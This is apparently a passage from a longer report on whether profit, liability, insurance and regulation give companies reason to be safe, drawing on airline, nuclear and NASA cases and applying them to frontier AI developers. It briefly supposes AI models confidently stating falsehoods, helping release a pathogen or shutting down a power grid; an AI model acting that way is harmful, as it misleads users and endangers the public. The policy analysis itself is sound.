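The transport economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, puts this reasoning into a simple model of an airline. S is the chance that a flight avoids a crash. On every flight the airline pays for prevention, e(S), which covers things like pilot training and maintenance, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If there is a crash, the airline loses D, which includes the aircraft, compensation, higher premiums and lost passengers. Its expected cost of safety per flight is:

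e(S) + (1 − S) × D

When safety is low, extra prevention reduces the cost of crashes by more than the prevention itself costs. The combined cost of prevention and crashes is lowest where one more step of prevention costs exactly what it saves. Savage concludes that a rational airline would never choose less safety than this, because adding safety would both cut its costs and please its passengers.

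Profit therefore supports a minimum level of safety, but that level depends on D, which counts only the airline's own losses. If a crash kills people on the ground and no court makes the airline pay, D does not include their deaths, so even this argument from self-interest depends partly on law.

For profit to reward a high level of safety, four conditions have to hold:

- The company bears most of the cost of its failures.
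- Customers can see how safe it is, or at least infer it.
- It expects to stay in business long enough to suffer from a bad reputation.
- Failures happen often enough for managers, customers and insurers to learn from them.

Airlines do badly on the second and fourth conditions. Passengers can easily compare fares, but they can't inspect maintenance, and Moses and Savage (1990) point out in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that crashes are too rare and random for passengers to learn much from them. Insurance doesn't reward careful airlines either, because insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record, so a careful airline pays for its careless rivals. Moses and Savage do not conclude that airlines must spend too little on safety, since passengers may overestimate the danger of flying, and in some economic models companies choose extra safety to build a reputation. In practice,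 airlines rarely advertise their safety records against one another, and statisticians usually can't tell which of several similar airlines in the same region is safer.

Companies can also cheat when customers can't see quality. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) describes "fly-by-night" companies that charge the price of a safe service, skimp on what customers can't see, and leave the industry before their reputation suffers. Other newcomers are honest but inexperienced. They know what training and equipment cost today, but the benefit is avoiding a few crashes over many years, and they may not know what a crash would cost them. A company close to bankruptcy can save money by cutting maintenance and, if an aircraft then crashes, declare bankruptcy to escape the claims.

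Savage gives these as reasons people expected economic deregulation to make American transport more dangerous. Accident rates fell instead, so the theory identifies weak points but doesn't show how often companies exploit them.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

The first condition, that the company pays for its failures, does not hold when a failure can do more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth 10, in any unit, and runs a 1% chance each year of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 1% of 1,000, or 10 a year. But limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, which is 10. Their expected loss is therefore 1% of 10, or 0.1 a year, a hundredth of the expected harm.

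Now suppose the company could halve the risk by spending 1 a year. This would prevent expected harm of 5, which is a good bargain for society. But it would save the shareholders only 0.05, so they would refuse if they cared only about money. If the possible harm were 5 instead of 1,000, the company could pay for all of it, and the threat of a lawsuit would work as intended.

Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it might do "judgment-proof". The example slightly understates what the owners of such a company could lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric to explain that owners whose company fails also lose the profits they expected to make later. If the 10 covers only what the company owns today, and future profits are worth another 20, the expected loss rises to 0.3, which is still far below 10.

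In the same model, how much care a company takes depends on what is most likely to put it out of business. If the main threat is an accident, the company may take even more care than society needs. If the main threat is poor sales, it will take less care than the simple example predicts, because every unit spent on safety makes that failure more likely.

### What a fatal crash costs an airline

Researchers have tried to measure the financial penalty for an accident with event studies, which compare a company's share price after a crash with the price predicted from the wider market. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, also looked at ticket sales. Airlines carry insurance against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against passengers staying away, so lost demand ought to be the main financial penalty. Borenstein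 and Zimmerman found little or no loss of demand after crashes before airline deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss after crashes since then.

The drop in share prices was small. Havelaar, summarizing this research, puts it at 0.94% on the day of the crash. A later study of American airlines found a drop of 2.7% over the first few days. Another found that the effect disappeared within a week when ten or fewer people died, but was larger and lasted longer when more than a hundred did.

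Moses and Savage estimated that an airline lost an average of $4.5 million in share value after a crash. They put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because an airline saves very little when a seat flies empty, so losing $40 million in revenue should reduce share value by much more than $4.5 million. The evidence for the loss of demand was also weak. Either loss is a small fraction of the harm. The US Department of Transportation later valued preventing one death at $9.1 million, so by that measure a crash that kills a hundred people does roughly $900 million of damage. Adjusting for inflation since the 1980s closes only a little of the gap.

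Aircraft makers lose more than airlines do after some fatal crashes. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that makers lost an average of $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits did not account for all of the loss. This fits the theory, because a structural flaw may affect every aircraft of the same type, and the airlines that buy aircraft know far more about them than passengers know about airlines.

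An airline's share price may fall only slightly after a crash because investors think the crash was bad luck, so a small fall doesn't prove that the market ignores safety. Scheraga and Ornstein were more skeptical in *Market forces and airline safety*. They found large share movements after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and saw no direct incentive to improve safety.

Public concern about flying seems to influence airlines largely through government. In *Review of Regulatory Emphasis on Transportation Safety in the United States, 2002–2009*, Waycaster, Matsumura and colleagues (2018) calculated that new federal rules cost about $31 million for each death on a commercial airline, compared with $150,000 for each death in a private vehicle. They also interpreted earlier economic research as showing that market forces do not give airlines enough reason to improve safety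 further.

### Which AI failures cost the company money

AI companies have a strong commercial reason to fix some failures. Chatbots still state falsehoods confidently, and customers notice. Trout expects a company that solved this problem to gain a large advantage over its rivals. These failures are frequent and affect paying customers, so all four conditions roughly hold.

The conditions under which profit rewards reliability are mostly absent for rare catastrophes, such as a model helping a criminal release a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. Most of the victims would not be customers, and buyers can't see whether one model is slightly less likely than another to cause such a disaster. There is no run of earlier cases to learn from. Many AI startups lose money and depend on investors who expect fast growth, so falling behind a rival is a more immediate threat to them than a disaster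 that may never happen. Rivals can also copy the results of a company's safety research without paying for it.

Character.AI, known for its chatbot companions, shows how far liability can reach when the victims are identifiable. Families sued the company over the deaths of users who were minors, and could do so because the young people had used its product. Other companion services now have a good reason to check how their chatbots talk to teenagers.

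Even here, the lawsuits came only after the deaths, and liability may be only partly effective. If a court awarded families more than such a company was worth, they would not receive the full amount, and its shareholders would lose only their shares, as in the example of the company worth 10. After a catastrophe, the shortfall could be thousands of times larger, and there might be no earlier, smaller cases to warn the rest of the industry.

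### What courts could do

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts could already hold AI companies to safety standards that are officially voluntary. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is not decisive. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo.

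Kierans and colleagues think a court could treat the AI Risk Management Framework the same way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes this framework, and in its guidance for generative AI it suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading companies do not appear to have such a plan, and Kierans and colleagues think they may already be breaching their duty.

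A court might reject this legal argument, and even if it didn't, a claimant would still have to show that the missing plan caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge how difficult this is in medicine, where patients often can't tell whether a doctor's mistake or faulty software injured them. They want companies to document their tests and risk decisions throughout development, partly so that courts can trace responsibility. They expect careful companies to benefit because good records would help their defense, but a company whose records would reveal problems might prefer not to keep them. A proposed European directive would have given claimants access to such records for high-risk systems, but the EU dropped it in 2025.

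They also use the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. The Act caps what American nuclear operators can owe after an accident, and they suggest that a similar cap could reward AI companies that submit to federal certification. A cap makes a company's risk predictable but, as they acknowledge, does not limit the damage an accident can do. Like bankruptcy, it also weakens a company's incentive to take care, so the certification would have to make up for that.

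### What insurers could do

Insurance turns the risk of an unlikely disaster into a yearly cost. If the company worth 10 had to insure itself for 100, a fair premium would be 1% of 100, or 1 a year. That is ten times its shareholders' expected loss without insurance, and the company could lower the premium by convincing the insurer that it had become safer. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because somebody else will pay. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, asks when insurers reduce harm more than moral hazard increases it.

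Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or insist on particular precautions. Some, for example, require extra login checks before selling insurance against hacking. An insurer that covers several rivals doesn't mind which of them wins, so it has less reason to let any of them cut corners. It can also pay for safety research that benefits them all.

Insurers probably cover most of the small harms from AI, but their policies exclude many of the worst ones, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore proposes a law that would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. A developer could not buy this cover from its own subsidiary, which would have little power to discipline its parent. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that few would voluntarily offer more than about $500 million. So the developers would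 have to form a mutual, an insurer that they own jointly, or the government would have to make existing insurers share the risk.

Trout doubts that the main problem is companies being judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. No company seems able to buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, though several startups could not. But the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers can cover, and a pandemic could do trillions of dollars of damage. Harm on that scale could leave even the largest companies judgment-proof.

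Pricing is another difficulty. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but very badly with ones they had not imagined, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001. The standard of liability also affects insurers' incentives. Where courts judge negligence by the industry's normal practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce its payouts by keeping that standard low. Trout prefers strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

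American nuclear operators already had liability insurance when Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. Afterwards they set up a mutual insurer, which covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself, but notes that it relies on a federal regulator that can revoke a plant's license when pressure from other operators fails.

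## The view that culture needs binding law behind it

Some scholars of regulation think most dangerous industries need a threat like the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant. In their view, a company's own rules and habits provide most of its day-to-day safety, but managers may drop them when they become expensive unless the state can punish the company for it.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) accepts much of the culture-first view. He thinks a corporation's culture affects the safety of its products more than anything else does, and that companies can inspect themselves better than governments can. At one Australian drug factory, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and staff knew the date in advance. But a company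 able to regulate itself may be unwilling to. Braithwaite expects managers to follow safety advice that is cheap or soon pays for itself, and often to ignore the rest.

### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

His solution is enforced self-regulation, which works as follows:

1. The company writes rules for its own hazards.
2. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft, and no company's rules may fall below minimum standards set by the legislature.
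3. An internal compliance group checks that staff obey the rules and recommends discipline when they don't. Government inspectors mostly audit this group, though they also make some spot checks of their own.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. The state can prosecute the company for breaking its own approved rules.

The duty to report strengthens the people inside a company who already care about safety. A safety director who objects to a launch can rely on more than the merits of the argument, because overruling the objection will bring an investigation. *Roles of Risk Managers*, a 2019 literature review, notes that one scholar calls such people "double agents" because they enforce rules inside the company and also lobby regulators on its behalf. The review describes regulation as a source of power they can use to impose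 order on the rest of the organization.

Braithwaite's example is Allied Chemical, which polluted the James River with the chemical Kepone. Kepone earned the company $600,000 a year in profit, and the pollution cost it about fifty times that, almost $30 million, in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary restitution. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite has little doubt that a compliance group with a duty to report would have forced the company to act. That is plausible, since top managers had so much to lose, but it is a guess about one case.

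Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982, though Braithwaite knew of no industry that had combined them all. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan.

A frontier AI company's safety framework is already a set of rules that the company has written for its own hazards. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the company would need a regulator's approval to adopt or weaken the framework, and breaking it would be an offense. Three American states have passed laws on such frameworks, according to the campaign group ARI (2026).

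### The enforcement pyramid

Prosecuting every breach would be slow and expensive, and it would antagonize people who were trying to comply. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) therefore suggest that regulators start gently, become tougher only when a company resists, and return to gentle treatment when it starts to cooperate. The regulator first tries persuasion. If the company keeps resisting, the regulator sends a warning letter, imposes a fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's license, and finally revokes it. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, with persuasion.

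Part of the argument comes from game theory. A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years both do better by cooperating than by fighting, but the company may be tempted to exploit a trusting regulator. A good strategy for the regulator is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first, retaliating when the company cheats, and forgiving it when it stops. A company that expects this treatment has a selfish reason to cooperate.

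The rest of the argument comes from watching inspections. Managers of nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, because they thought the law or the residents deserved it. Inspectors who treat such people as crooks can destroy that goodwill. They also learn less, because staff are more willing to point out problems to a friendly inspector. But some managers will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades, and many are conscientious one month and greedy the next. Inspectors can't reliably predict which they will meet, so it makes sense to begin with trust and keep sanctions in reserve. The threat of sanctions also gives conscientious managers leverage with their own bosses. One nursing home administrator said that without inspectors, "we'd have no power with the proprietor."

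The middle steps make the threat believable. If a broadcasting regulator's only penalty is taking a television station off the air, the station knows the regulator won't use it over a minor breach.

There is less evidence that severe powers make gentle regulation work. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them, as the theory predicts. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others, and an agency might also leave its powers unused because it is too friendly with the industry. Tit-for-tat is also weaker where an accident could be catastrophic, because retaliating afterwards is too late. There, the regulator has to punish small breaches even when they have not hurt anyone.

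### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it saves:

chance of detection × penalty > saving from non-compliance

Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping some safety tests, and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. A $30 million penalty would cost the company $6 million on average, so it would still gain by skipping the tests. Only a penalty above $50 million would deter it. If the compliance director's duty to report raised the chance of detection to 80%, any penalty above $12.5 million would be enough.

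The same calculation shows how a stricter rule can backfire, a point Braithwaite takes from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Suppose the penalty is $60 million and a company that breaks the rule has a one-in-five chance of paying it, so the average penalty is $12 million. If the regulator requires so many tests that they cost $15 million, a company that used to comply will now risk the penalty instead.

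Fines are also limited, because the law may cap them and no company can pay more than it is worth. Suppose the largest possible fine is $40 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the company would lose $8 million on average, which is less than it saves. But suppose the regulator can instead halt the company's operations until it runs the missing tests. If the company makes $3 million a day, a 30-day halt would cost it $90 million, or $18 million on average. The cost grows with the size of the business and with each day that the company resists. In a race, the company may also lose customers to rivals that are still operating.

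A halt also removes the hazard, which matters when a threat does not work. Some regulators told Braithwaite's team about nursing home owners who let the state put them out of business rather than obey. But a halt also hurts customers, so a regulator will hesitate to order one and still needs lesser sanctions. The regulator should also tell companies what would trigger a halt, because they can't prepare to meet criteria they don't know. ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

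### A common floor under competition

Law can also help a company that wants to be careful but fears that a rival will undercut it. Suppose two companies, A and B, would each earn 10 units before paying for safety. Taking care costs 3. If only one company takes care, the other gains 3 of its profits by being cheaper or faster. Each company that cuts corners makes accidents more likely, and the resulting loss of customers' trust in the whole industry costs both companies 3 on average. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

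| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
| A cuts corners | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever company B does, company A earns 3 more by cutting corners, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut corners and earn 4 each, although they would each earn 7 if both took care. A company with an excellent safety culture could still take care, but it would earn 1 while its rival earned 10, and it might not survive long.

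Now suppose the law adds a penalty of 20 for cutting corners, with a 20% chance of detection, so the average penalty is 4. A company that cuts corners while its rival takes care now earns 6, less than the 7 it would earn by taking care. If its rival cuts corners, it earns 0 by doing the same and 1 by taking care. Both companies therefore take care, avoid the penalty, and earn more than they did without the law. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. However, a company may also hope to shape the rules in its own favor.

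The result depends on the numbers. If customers could see which company was safer and paid more for that safety, being careful might be profitable without a law. Rivals can also sometimes keep an informal agreement for years, but only if each can see when the other cheats, which is hard when cuts to safety work are easy to hide.

Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience with American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey, provided the 5% faced a credible threat. These are one official's impressions, but they suggest that a shared minimum standard matters most to ordinary firms that will behave well if doing so doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

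National law may not reach every rival. Braithwaite (2022) points out that the companies most to blame for a harm may be offshore, though he thinks threats from national regulators can still help prevent harm abroad.

### Methods, results and plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare three kinds of rule in *Management-Based Regulation*. Some prescribe methods, such as a particular piece of safety equipment. These work well when companies operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because the regulator can find one good method and require everyone to use it. Others prescribe results, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let each company decide how to meet it. These work well when the regulator can measure the result cheaply.

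When companies differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify its hazards and plan how to control them. American meat inspectors look at and smell carcasses, but microbes are hard to detect that way. So since the 1990s, each plant has also had to find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and plan what to do when a limit is exceeded. This is looser than Braithwaite's scheme because plants don't need advance approval for their plans.

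Sometimes the law only needs to make companies plan. Suppose a study of a factory has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves $1 million, and otherwise finds nothing. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so a company won't voluntarily pay $150,000 for it. If the law requires the study and the study finds the change, the company will make it without further pressure. But if the study finds a danger to outsiders that is expensive to fix, the law also has to penalize the company for not fixing it. This may often be true of tests of frontier models, since fixing a danger could mean delaying a release.

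Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI. General-purpose models have too many uses for one set of tests to cover, and they change too quickly for fixed design rules. Coglianese and Crum would still allow specific rules for well-understood problems. For example, a chatbot asked for self-harm instructions might have to give crisis line details. Rules about results seem especially unsuitable for catastrophes, because a regulator can measure the result only after the harm has happened.

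### The case against binding rules

Regulators are especially at risk of capture, or coming to serve the industry they oversee, when they negotiate with one company at a time. Environmental groups will fight a weak national standard but may never notice a weak permit for one factory. Company lawyers will study the draft rules more closely than any official. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the friendly relations that make persuasion work also make capture and corruption easier.

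They would respond by including citizens' groups in the negotiations. Braithwaite would also keep some limits national and non-negotiable, such as the amount of coal dust in the air. Something similar to including citizens' groups has worked in mining, where protests by local miners forced the federal agency to reverse its approval of some roof plans. But miners knew their own roofs and had an obvious reason to complain, while the people an AI disaster might hurt are scattered, and few of them could judge a company's safety tests.

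Binding rules can also keep immature practices in place, and AI safety testing is much younger than drug testing. Even in the drug industry, leading companies complained to Braithwaite that federal rules sometimes forced them to use second-best controls. Braithwaite replies that a company can revise its own rules without waiting for the regulator to rewrite everyone's. If researchers discovered a new cause of cancer, willing companies could adopt stricter rules at once while the regulator argued with the others. Approval would still take time. Officials needed a couple of working days for most mine plans but up to thirty for an innovative one, and for now almost any plan for a frontier model would be innovative.

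HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* reports a more basic objection from Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute. She argues that rules based on managing risk can't prevent harms that nobody can forecast. Her objection applies to any safety plan, voluntary or compulsory. A regulator with the power to halt operations could at least limit an unforeseen harm, though perhaps only after it had hurt someone.

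Small firms may not be able to afford an independent compliance group. Braithwaite would have government inspectors check these firms directly, and would let the firms copy a larger company's rules or choose a standard set. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, which would exempt most startups. But an exempt company can undercut a regulated one, so the exemption should end before a small developer can build systems as dangerous as those its larger rivals can build.

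The threat of punishment may also make people less candid. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug laboratories to set up quality assurance units, companies warned that staff would write bland reports if inspectors could read them. The FDA agreed not to ask for the units' findings in routine inspections. Braithwaite suggests a compromise in which internal reports stay private as long as managers act on them. This protects honest discussion but gives managers a reason to discourage the compliance group from finding anything. He would counter that with audits, spot checks and prosecutions of directors who hide violations.

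Braithwaite concedes that no rule can make a compliance group fully independent, since managers can always cut its budget or give it bad offices. Outside auditors might be freer to object, although ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow them only if the government approved them and kept its own power to act. At some American drug companies, only the president could overrule the quality control director, and had to do so in writing. Few presidents would risk their reputation to save one batch of medicine. The head of an AI company might depend on a single model for most of a year's revenue, and would find it much harder to accept an objection to releasing it.

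## Whether losing spare staff, time and money weakens safety

A compliance group can object only to problems that somebody has had time to find. Good habits, such as investigating near misses and looking for evidence against the obvious explanation, also take time away from production. Spare staff, time and money make room for this work, but a manager who needs savings can usually cut them without any immediate harm.

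### What slack does

Slack, meaning spare staff, time and money, helps an organization handle surprises. With a spare crew, a plant can repair a failed pump without taking people off another job. Slack also gives a second person time to check work that is probably fine, and it lets staff learn by training in simulators or finding out why a valve stuck.

Small cuts can do more damage than their size suggests. Suppose one engineer answers a plant's safety questions, which arrive at random and take a day each on average, though some take much longer. Queueing theory gives the average wait before the engineer starts on a new question:

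wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time idle) × average time per question

If an engineer is busy half the time, people wait one day for them. At 80% busy the wait is four days, and at 95% it is nineteen. If a manager tries to save money by filling three-quarters of the idle time of an engineer who is idle one day in five, people wait almost five times as long, and some will probably stop asking.

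### How work drifts toward the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how organizations can become less safe without deciding to. He pictures work as moving inside a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the organization goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pushes move the work toward the third edge, because people are always trying small variations in how they do things and tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

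People get plenty of warning as they approach the first two limits, since accountants notice losses and tired people complain. They get much less warning near the safety limit, because dangerous systems usually have several defenses and breaking one has no visible effect. A technician who skips a check usually sees no harm from it. Whether it was safe to skip depends on whether other people have been skipping theirs, which the technician can't see.

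Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all affected its stability, and a move to a different port had changed how the crew docked. The people responsible for design, cargo, passengers and schedules worked separately, each trying to save money or time, and none of them could see how little safety margin was left. Rasmussen thinks that in cases like this, if the final mistake had been prevented, another would have set off the accident.

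In this model, a campaign for safety culture counteracts the other two pressures, but only while someone sustains it. Rasmussen also warns those who want more slack that when an organization widens its safety margin, people tend to adapt and use up the extra room, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. He would rather make the limit visible, so that people know when they are close to it.

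Rasmussen's model is conceptual, and nobody can measure how close an organization is to the edge of safe operation. A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift toward that edge, which suggests the account is coherent but can't show that real organizations behave this way. Rasmussen also overstates the role of markets when he lists Chernobyl, which had no competitors, among the accidents that grew out of an "aggressive, competitive environment".

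### Money and trouble at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants provide some of the best evidence on whether a shortage of money starts this drift. *On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) brings together several statistical studies and adds a close comparison of two plants. It uses "significant events", a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) category, as its sign of drift. These events, most of which hurt nobody, included complicated shutdowns, unplanned releases of radioactivity and the deterioration of important safety equipment.

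Across 74 nuclear plants between 1980 and 1985, a low return on the owner's assets tended to come before a higher number of significant events. Accident-prone plants also lose money, so a simple comparison within one year could not have shown whether low returns led to events or events led to low returns. *Organization and Safety in Nuclear Power Plants*, the original analysis by Marcus, Nichols and colleagues, covered five safety measures and found that financial resources had significant effects once it allowed for delay. But it tested many factors on few plants, and some of the factors may have moved together, so it is hard to be sure how much money mattered by itself. A follow-up, *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), found that the most consistent predictor of a plant's performance was its own past performance.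 Plants that performed poorly tended to keep doing so, for reasons that a year or two of profits can't fully explain.

Later events support La Porte. Plants with more significant events also received more violations from the NRC, and plants with more major violations produced less power. Their owners then spent more. In the second half of the 1980s, spending on operations and maintenance rose by 77% at plants on the NRC's watch list, those it suspected of having the worst safety problems, and by 36% at other plants. Marcus and Nichols take these figures from the federal Energy Information Administration, which attributed more than half of the industry's rise in such costs since 1974 to regulation. Significant events became less common between 1985 and 1988 as spending grew. Other things changed in those years too, but the regulator seems to have forced owners to pay for some of the slack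 they had lost or never had.

This also makes spending a misleading measure of safety. In 1989, spending was rising fastest at the plants with the worst problems.

### Two plants before and after a budget cut

In 1992 and 1994, Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 managers at two nuclear facilities, which they gave the pseudonyms Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven. Medallion Juncture was one of the few in the country that experts considered world class, while Peninsula Haven was one of the most troubled. They used the same reactor technology and had started up at about the same time.

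Medallion Juncture had used its spare resources to anticipate problems. Staff examined every major component every five years, including parts the manufacturer said needed no extra attention. More than 40 people worked in training. Licensed senior operators earned premium pay, which the staff called a "golden handcuff", and five of the first six people the facility had hired were still there. Peninsula Haven at first ran its reactors like a coal plant, where workers could let a boiler wear out and then overhaul it. It skipped preventive maintenance that the manufacturer had not asked for, and one of its reactors suffered severe damage. After each embarrassment, it hired consultants, replaced managers and started programs it rarely finished.

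Then both owners told their facilities to produce power cheaply. Medallion Juncture had to cut its budget by as much as 4%, and managers looked for savings in overtime, travel, supplies and equipment. Its engineers had more to do and were no longer sure they could be as watchful as before. Managers scheduled one refueling shutdown to be among the shortest in the facility's history, but unexpected work forced the staff to improvise. The NRC sent a special investigation team, and management responded with more supervision and paperwork. In these respects, the better facility was starting to resemble the worse one, Peninsula Haven. Peninsula Haven cut the number of senior operators and their retraining time, and gave preventive maintenance a low priority.

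A 4% cut seems too small to have caused all this. Medallion Juncture's equipment was also wearing out, and its experienced staff were aging and hard to replace, so the cut may have been only part of the problem. Marcus and Nichols warn that they relied on managers' own accounts and chose two extreme cases. Neither facility had a catastrophe. The comparison shows how a shortage of slack might change the way people work, but not how often it leads to disaster.

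It also supports their point that organizations have to use their resources well. Peninsula Haven paid for several consulting firms, a new administrative building and nearly a thousand changes to its procedures. The same money might have paid for a working maintenance program.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer more data because there are more of them and they have more accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) the year before. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

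Good management might explain both profits and safety, so Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link between profits and safety was stronger in this comparison. It was clearest among the smaller airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that federal inspectors may watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety spending in a bad year. If so, a regulator can partly protect safety from a company's financial troubles. Marcus and Nichols point out that Rose had data on the airlines' profits but not on what they did with them.

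According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One explanation is that small savings are most tempting when they would be enough to reach the goal. Airlines far above the goal don't need the savings, and those far below can't reach it by trimming maintenance. Madsen doubts that managers make this trade consciously. If this explanation is right, a rich company may still take risks because it is about to miss a target.

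### Millstone

Northeast Utilities owned three reactors at Millstone, Connecticut. In the mid-1980s it set out to become a low-cost producer, and it kept cutting costs for a decade despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. An NRC document describes one employee who received no money to test a valve at Unit 1. He had to rely on the available records, and concluded that after 22 years without maintenance, the valve would leak.

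The NRC was slow to act. It put Millstone on its watch list in January 1996, and its chair, Shirley Jackson, later acknowledged that this was late. By that June, the NRC (1996) had barred all the reactors from restarting without its approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the NRC for not making plant owners fix long-standing problems, which let conditions worsen, "making safety margins smaller". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/Safety by Intent #53* quotes this finding to argue that the NRC sets good rules but enforces them badly.

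The cuts also turned out badly for shareholders. Checking that the plants matched their design documents, one part of the recovery, cost more than $500 million. The company never reopened Unit 1 and later auctioned off its power plants. MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* that managers had good reason to accept the risk of a shutdown, because most of the loss would fall on shareholders, customers and the public. The board did not stop them. This is a problem for the view that profit rewards reliability, because managers may not share their company's reasons to avoid a disaster.

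Bruce Kenyon, whom the company brought in to rescue Millstone, denied that cost-cutting had caused its decline and blamed poor leadership. He told Nuclear Engineering International that Millstone's resources were "not out of line with the rest of industry", though the company had spent them inefficiently. Kenyon had not made the cuts himself, so he had less reason than his predecessors to excuse them. But a plant can have an average budget and still have too little money for a particular valve, especially if it wastes some of that budget. His account fits Marcus and Nichols's point about using resources well, but it does not really clear the cost-cutters, because they were also responsible for how the company spent the remaining money.

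### Shortages without a market

NASA had very few paying customers, but its managers still had to meet budgets and deliver launches. Before Challenger broke apart in 1986, the agency had cut the quality control staff at its Marshall center from 615 to 88, according to figures cited by Marcus and Nichols. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, investigators again traced the accident partly to political and budget decisions that the White House, Congress and NASA's own leaders had made years earlier. In both cases, engineers had worried about the fault that destroyed the shuttle. More inspectors might have given those worries more weight, but only if managers had listened.

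The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with organizations that manage high risk well, and concluded that NASA lacked the traits that might have prevented the accident. In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) argue that this was the wrong standard, because NASA was never a high-reliability organization in human spaceflight and could not have been one. The Berkeley group's criterion about trial and error helps explain why, since NASA was flying an experimental vehicle it could never fully test on the ground. Restoring the lost inspectors could have made the shuttle safer, but probably not safe in the way that air traffic control is. Boin and Schulman prefer to assess NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization, a term close to the one Rochlin had suggested.

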